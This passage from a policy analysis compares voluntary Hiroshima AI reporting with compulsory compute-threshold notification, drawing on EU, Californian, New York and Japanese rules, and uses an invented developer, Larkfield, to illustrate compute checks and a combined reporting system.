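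According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response.

### A small office and a cautious start

Counts of the AI Office's staff also vary. Stan's figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates frontier models dates from late July. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that more than 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. ABC News reported that the office was taking on 38 more people, but not how many would join the safety unit. About 40 is a reasonable estimate of the unit's size in autumn 2026.

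The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these discussions are not enough. By the end of November it did not appear to have fined any developer under these rules or ordered one to withdraw a model. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of a recall, but only for extreme cases.

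Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Uuk also summarised a New York Times investigation which found that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter rules, but Voss is a centre-right ally of the Commission's president and not an obvious opponent of the Commission.

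Four months is a short time to investigate a company and fine it lawfully, so the absence of fines is weak evidence that the powers will go unused. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that early enforcement choices will still influence whether developers treat the EU's Code of Practice as a serious compliance framework or as a gesture.

### Penalties in California and New York

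California can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a large frontier developer, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The penalty applies to a developer that:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk;
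- fails to follow its own published safety framework.

A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

California's ban on false statements also applies to documents the state does not require, so it seems to cover what a large frontier developer writes about catastrophic risk in a Hiroshima report. A developer that lies in such a report might lose its OECD listing and could also face a $1 million penalty in California. However, a developer that does not disclose a training run breaks no Californian rule.

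From 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to sue large frontier developers for failing to file reports or making false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

These amounts are small for the companies concerned. Even for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The EU's maximum is at least 15 times higher as a share of turnover. A lawsuit by a state would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over internal documents, which may worry it more than the fine.

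### Checking a number and checking a description

A compute figure is easier to check than a description of a company's practices, but only for someone with the right records. Suppose an outsider learns that Larkfield used 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 59 days of pre-training, and nothing else. At full speed, those chips could have performed

4,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (59 × 86,400) ≈ 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

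At the usual 20 to 60 per cent of peak speed, the true figure could be from 4.0 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. The outsider could reject a claim that pre-training took only 10^24 FLOP, because the chips would have had to run at 5 per cent of their peak speed. But the range includes the threshold, so the outsider could not tell whether Larkfield had passed it.

The Commission could confirm the 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP used for pre-training almost exactly by requesting the chip logs, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Those records would not cover the other 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which came from generating synthetic data and from later training, perhaps on different chips in another building. An inspector would have to know about this work to ask for its records. The Commission could therefore expose a large lie about compute fairly easily, but would find it harder to detect an omission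 near the threshold.

Statements in a Hiroshima report vary more in how far outsiders can check them.

| Statement | Evidence that could confirm it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Chip logs, cloud bills, parameter and token counts | The developer and any cloud company it used |
| The company watermarks its images | Tests of the product | Anyone with a suitable detector |
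| An outside firm tested the model | The contract and the firm's confirmation | The developer and the firm |
| Only staff who need access can reach the model's weights | Access records and a security audit | The developer and any auditor |
| A committee reviews every release | Minutes and interviews | The developer |

Even with the minutes of a company's review committee, an auditor might struggle to decide whether the reviews were any good. The committee could have met before every release and approved each one in five minutes. The company's statement that the committee reviewed every release would then be true but misleading. By contrast, a compute figure has one correct value, at least after the regulator has defined what to count.

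EU law allows checks on what developers report, but these may not yet be routine. In an open letter to the EU's leaders, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) argued that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. They also want the Commission to go beyond information requests where necessary, up to fines and the removal of models from the market.

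### The record of voluntary commitments

If outsiders cannot check most of a voluntary report, they have to rely partly on the company's record of keeping its word. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. The institute's reviewers concluded that these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

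According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement, so they are less reliable than the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy.

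Companies have also missed promised deadlines. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were among those that committed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. In July 2026, the institute was still urging both to publish a full framework. Mistral may have written one without publishing it, since signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send their frameworks to the AI Office. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls, but this objection to the grading does not explain the missing framework.

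Most organisations in the Hiroshima framework's first round renewed their reports, but fewer than half of those that pledged a version 2.0 report had delivered one by the end of November. These promises are much easier to keep than a promise to stop developing a model while rivals continue. The weakened pause pledges suggest that companies revise voluntary commitments when they become hard to keep, but they don't show that those companies also lie about matters such as their ethics committees. A Hiroshima report can be accurate when a company files it but outdated six months later because the company has abandoned a policy it describes.

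### Whether verification would drive companies away

Defenders of the framework can reply that the OECD would get fewer reports if it checked them. Bogen and colleagues credit the framework's flexibility with attracting a wide range of participants, and some people at the Tokyo meeting objected even to a ranking. A school or a firm with eight employees probably wouldn't pay an auditor to confirm answers it had given voluntarily.

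In the earlier model of disclosure, an audit that doubled the cost of a report to 20 units would reduce the share of companies reporting from 80 to 60 per cent when observers are well informed. But the model assumes that a report reveals a company's quality exactly, which an unchecked report does not. With audits, the OECD would receive fewer reports but would have a reason to believe them.

The objection is also weaker for frontier developers, which can easily afford an audit. OpenAI reports that outside auditors already review its security. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits and recommends that Google DeepMind and Meta adopt independent auditing.

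The OECD could ask companies to disclose outside audits without requiring them to commission any. For each main section of the questionnaire, it could ask whether anyone outside the organisation checked the answers, who they were, what they were allowed to see, and where readers can find a summary of the results. A small firm with no outside review could answer "no" in a few seconds. California already requires a limited version of this disclosure. Large frontier developers must state in their transparency reports the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model.

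If companies disclosed who had audited their answers, auditors would put their reputations at risk, and customers could ask why one supplier's answers had been checked and another's had not. Some audits could still be unreliable, because the company would choose the auditor, pay for the audit and decide what to show the auditor.

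## Whether voluntary reporting can replace notification

A government can rely on voluntary reports alone, keep them alongside a notification law, or combine the two in one system. Japan has come closest to the first option. The researchers who compared the OECD's questionnaire with EU law expect the two to work side by side. No one appears to have proposed a complete combined system, although governments have tried or proposed parts of one.

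### The case for voluntary reports alone

The argument for doing without compulsory notification is that voluntary reporting is cheaper, works across borders and adapts faster than a statute. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications makes part of this case in its AI guidelines, arguing that AI develops faster than governments can write and enforce laws and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. It therefore prefers to set goals and encourage companies to meet them voluntarily.

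The OECD added questions about AI agents 15 months after launching its first questionnaire, while the EU still uses the compute threshold it adopted in 2024. The OECD could move this quickly partly because answering its questions is voluntary. When a government changes a legal duty, companies need time to object and prepare.

Dropping notification would save little money, because the first EU notice is brief. Testing, security and incident reporting cost far more, but a government could reduce those duties and still keep the notice.

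A stronger argument for voluntary reporting is that any government can read a Hiroshima report without passing a law or having a market large enough to make foreign developers obey its rules, whereas EU notifications go only to the AI Office.

Supporters could add that notification laws have no record of success yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, concludes that it is too early to assess how the new transparency laws in the EU, South Korea and California will affect companies' practices or harm from AI. That is a fair point, but no one has shown that Hiroshima reports reduce harm either. None of these arguments shows how voluntary reporting would inform a government about a developer that chooses not to report.

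### Japan's voluntary approach

Japan's AI law, the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Government of Japan, 2025), has no compute threshold, duty to notify or penalties. Most of it concerns what the government must do. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. Article 16 requires it to study how AI is developing, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice.

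Companies' main obligation is to cooperate with these measures (Article 7). An official could perhaps use Article 16 to ask a company whether it was training a large model, and the company would arguably have to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. According to NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, outsiders have sometimes mistaken this approach for "hands-off" regulation.

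In December 2025, the government connected the law to the Hiroshima process through the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development* (2025). The headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, wrote the guideline under Article 13 and addressed it to both Japanese and foreign companies. The guideline names the Hiroshima Code of Conduct among the international norms companies should use. A footnote recommends the Reporting Framework and management systems based on international standards as ways to manage AI risks. The headquarters expects companies that disclose this work to gain a competitive advantage.

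A Hiroshima report still has no legal effect in Japan. The University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* says Arisa Ema told a public event in Tokyo in November 2025 that a report does not directly constitute compliance with the Act. Ema led the work on the handbook for reporting companies and has advised the government on its AI guidelines. A report can, however, help a company prepare for what it may have to disclose. Japan had no duty to notify that Hiroshima reports could have replaced.

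#### Why so many Japanese companies reported

By Bogen and colleagues' count, Japanese companies filed nine of the first 24 reports, more than companies from any other country. Eight companies that had reported, including Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, spoke at the Tokyo event. NEC and NTT had been involved since the framework's early stages. NEC's Miho Naganuma gave two reasons for taking part. NEC thought the framework was likely to match future Japanese policy, because Japanese officials were so closely involved, and wanted industry's views reflected in the design. As a global company, NEC also wanted rules and terms it could use in many countries.

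ABEJA's representative said that an invitation from Ema had been a key trigger for taking part. The ministry's adviser Yoichi Iida acknowledged that reporting in English was a considerable burden for Japanese companies, and thanked Ema's team for producing a handbook in Japanese. NTT received more inquiries from institutional investors after publicising its work.

These companies had agreed to speak at an event promoting the framework, so they were likely to describe it favourably. Even so, their accounts suggest that to get the same response, another country would need both a law like Japan's and officials and academics willing to recruit companies and help them write their reports. NEC's first reason for taking part was partly that it expected future government policy, which weakens the case for replacing regulation with reports.

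#### The change of course in 2026

By June 2026, the Japanese government was revising its national AI plan, about six months after adopting it. It was concerned about cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In November it proposed changing the law.

A Cabinet Office working group presented a first draft of revisions to Japan's AI law on 11 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), the draft would require companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance to take safety measures. The government could demand reports, make recommendations and issue orders backed by penalties. A week later, 日本時事新聞 reported that the duties would cover AI that could be misused for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons such as chemical or biological agents.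 The duties would also apply to foreign companies, and only companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order would face penalties.

*Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the Japanese government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill on 27 November. The bill would require companies to report major incidents, according to a Kyodo news agency story summarised in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, adds that it would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and prison terms of up to a year. He lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among the companies it would cover.

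The first three of those companies had already filed Hiroshima reports, so the Japanese government wanted compulsory powers even over companies that had volunteered. Japan had done more than any other country to promote voluntary reporting, so its decision to seek these powers is strong evidence that voluntary reports are not enough for the most capable AI. It doesn't prove that officials found the reports inadequate, since their main worry seems to have been more dangerous models.

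Japan's bill is weaker evidence for a compute threshold. Japan plans to decide which models are covered by their performance, which could include a small but capable model that a compute threshold would miss. But officials can measure a model's performance only after the developer has trained it, so the bill may give them no warning of a training run. Parliament has not passed the bill, and the details may change.

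Japan's experience also weakens the argument that voluntary rules can be updated faster than laws. The government outlined its amendment 18 months after parliament passed the original law, while the OECD took 15 months to revise its questionnaire. The amendment will take longer to come into force, but the difference is smaller than supporters of voluntary rules might expect.

### What companies want

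Business organisations have asked more clearly for compatible rules than for an end to compulsory ones. In April 2025, the day before the first reports were due, Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) welcomed the framework as a "promising potential tool" for coherent AI governance. The group, which represents business in the OECD's work, stressed that companies would report voluntarily and at their own discretion. It also supported "regulatory interoperability", which in practice lets a company use the same terms and evidence under several countries' rules.

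Paula Goldman of Salesforce was blunter in her July 2026 article for the OECD. Under the heading "Fragmentation is the real threat", she complained that countries define risk and transparency differently. But she also wrote that governments need to play an active role in shaping how companies develop and use AI. Neither Goldman nor Business at OECD called for abolishing notification.

Governments could meet much of this demand by agreeing on how to count compute, without giving up notification. Larkfield, the invented developer, counts 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's definition but 8.1 × 10^24 if it includes only pre-training. If each country used its own definition, Larkfield would have to calculate its total several ways and might have to notify some governments but not others. With a common definition and form, it could send the same notice to all of them.

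### Keeping both

Writing in their own names on the OECD's website, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of CeSIA, the French AI safety organisation, argue for using the Hiroshima framework alongside EU regulation, as a complement rather than a replacement. CeSIA has no obvious interest in weakening the EU's rules, and it was one of three organisations that urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' reports.

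Inside Global Tech noted at the launch that neither the Code of Conduct nor the Reporting Framework is grounded in binding law. The OECD states in its disclaimers that it does not certify that listed organisations comply even with the Hiroshima Code, so a regulator would have little reason to accept a report as proof of compliance with any other rules.

CeSIA found that four-fifths of the questions in version 2.0 relate to EU requirements, though many only loosely. If Larkfield had prepared evidence for the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, it could reuse much of that evidence.

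| Evidence Larkfield has for the EU | Where it helps in a Hiroshima report | What Larkfield still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Severe risks, release decisions and governance | Summarise it and remove confidential parts |
| Test results | Methods of evaluating risk | Decide whether to publish any results |
| Security measures | Information security | Describe them without helping an attacker |
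| Incident procedures | Detecting and handling incidents | Decide whether to mention particular cases |
| Compute estimate | No matching question | Nothing, unless it volunteers the figure |
| Probably none | Projects that benefit society | Write a new answer |

The largest difference is in who can read the information. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer gives its model documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also supply information within 14 days to companies that build on its model and request it, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The developer keeps old versions of the documentation for ten years and must publish a summary of its training content, but it need not publish the documentation itself. A company that already builds on Larkfield's model can therefore get more from the EU documents than from a Hiroshima report. A customer still comparing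 suppliers, or a government outside the EU, may have only the Hiroshima report.

Using both systems makes good sense in the EU, which already has a notification law. Canada, for example, can read the public reports but has no compute-triggered notification for them to complement. If its government wants advance notice of large training runs, it has to legislate, make an agreement with a government that already receives notices, or persuade developers to notify it voluntarily.

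### How a combined system could work

A government could use a compute threshold to decide who must report, and a version of the Hiroshima questionnaire to decide what they must report. With Larkfield as the example, the system might have four steps:

1. **Notice.** Larkfield expects to use more than 10^25 FLOP, so it notifies its government within two weeks. It gives the model's name, the compute estimate and the planned release date. The government keeps the notice confidential.
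2. **Questionnaire.** Before releasing the model in June, Larkfield answers the OECD's questions for model developers. It also reports the final compute total, the results of a few common tests and whether anyone outside the company checked its answers.
3. **Publication.** Larkfield publishes most of its answers when it releases the model. Only the government sees weaknesses that Larkfield has not yet fixed and details of how it protects the model's weights. The public version marks each answer that Larkfield has withheld.
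4. **Voluntary reports.** A hospital that uses Larkfield's model can answer the questions for deployers, complete a shorter form or do nothing.

Several governments have adopted or proposed rules that resemble parts of this approach. Under the US Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal, companies would have reported large training runs and then answered the department's questions, but not in a public report. South Korea uses a compute threshold to decide who must submit the results of safety work. Japan's proposed law would combine safety duties with reporting, but it would use a performance threshold instead of a compute threshold.

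Besides a shorter form for organisations with limited capacity, Bogen and colleagues suggest adding accessible summaries with technical annexes for experts to the voluntary framework. They also suggest that organisations update their reports after a major change, such as a large gain in capability or a serious incident, instead of on a fixed schedule. They do not propose making reports compulsory above a compute threshold.

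#### Better questions

To replace notification, the current questionnaire would need more than a few extra questions. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, notes that an organisation can complete version 2.0 without naming any risk it faces. The OECD also doesn't ask which safeguard addresses which risk. *Unmitigated?* recommends that reporting frameworks require this link, and notes that companies could report against existing catalogues of safeguards. One such catalogue is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which has 72 subcategories of practices.

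Suppose Larkfield reports that it monitors user accounts for suspicious activity. If it must link this safeguard to a risk, it might say that monitoring helps catch people who use the model to write malicious software. A reader can then see that monitoring user accounts would not stop an employee from stealing the model, and look for a separate safeguard against theft.

#### Which faults would remain

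| Existing fault | Effect of the combined system |
|---|---|
| A frontier developer can decline to file a Hiroshima report | Removed for models above the threshold, where the law applies |
| An EU notice contains almost nothing about safety | Removed, because the developer must also answer the questionnaire |
| Hiroshima reports can omit compute, model names and test results | Removed for models above the threshold |
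| The public cannot see what developers tell the EU | Reduced, because developers publish most answers at release |
| Compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous | Kept |
| Developers write their own answers | Kept, unless the government has the staff and powers to check them |
| Some powerful models never leave the company | Kept, unless the law also covers internal development and use |

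The combined system might also make companies less candid. If a false answer could lead to a fine, their lawyers would probably remove passages that the companies might have included in a voluntary report. Governments could limit this by asking for specific facts and test results, which are harder to make vague than an essay about a company's approach.

Other governments would still see only the public answers, and only after release, unless they passed similar laws or agreed to share confidential information. But a common questionnaire would make it easier for each new country to join, because developers would already have most of the answers.

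#### The cost below the threshold

A hospital or bank that only uses other companies' models would have no new legal costs. A small developer would need to estimate its compute once. If it planned to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, the calculation would be

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about a hundredth of the threshold. An employee could do the sum in a few minutes, and the company would not need to monitor its total closely.

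A developer that expected to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have more work, because it would have to keep a running total of the compute it used. Using 12 per cent more than planned would take it over the threshold. The burden would therefore fall mainly on a few companies just below the threshold, which already run expensive training projects and should have most of the records.

Any firm below the threshold could still file a voluntary report, which would cost it no more than it does now.

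### Rewarding reports in public procurement

Governments can also use their purchasing to encourage voluntary reporting. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments in the Friends Group, and large companies that deploy AI, consider how "meaningful" Hiroshima reports could count in a supplier's favour when they award contracts or funding. This would give companies a commercial reason to report even if the public had never heard of the framework. Japan's 2025 guideline asks national and local governments to support AI through public procurement, but does not link this to Hiroshima reports.

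One objection to rewarding reports in procurement is that companies would write them to win contracts. Bogen and colleagues themselves found promotional passages in some reports and had difficulty verifying most answers. Suppose a government gives any bidder with a Hiroshima report 5 of the 100 points in a tender. One bidder spends €200,000 on outside testing and describes the results. Another spends two days writing about its commitment to safety. Both get 5 points, and the second can offer a lower price.

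The recommendation also deserves some caution because it might benefit donors to the Brookings Institution, which published the study. Those donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI services to governments and have all filed reports. One of the study's authors has since joined Amazon Web Services. Brookings discloses all of this and states that donations did not influence the findings. The proposal may still be sound, but these companies would find it easier than most small competitors to produce an impressive report.

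A government could reduce the problem by awarding points for evidence instead of for filing. For instance, it could ask for the outside tester's report and write the supplier's main answers into the contract, so that a false answer would be a breach. This would amount to scoring reports, and many companies object to scores that ignore differences between business models (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*). That objection is weaker in a tender, where the bidders offer similar products to the same customer.

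Ema and her colleagues propose that AI safety institutes advise companies on their reports, that authorities and courts act against deceptive claims, and that journalists, researchers and civil society groups look for false ones. A government buying AI has an advantage over all of these because it can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the evidence.

Voluntary reporting might become compulsory in practice for small suppliers. A firm with eight employees would have no duty to report under the combined system, but might need a report to sell software to a city council. The council could accept the shorter form for low-risk products. Procurement would have little influence over developers that do not sell to governments. It also usually begins after a product exists, which is too late for a warning about a training run.
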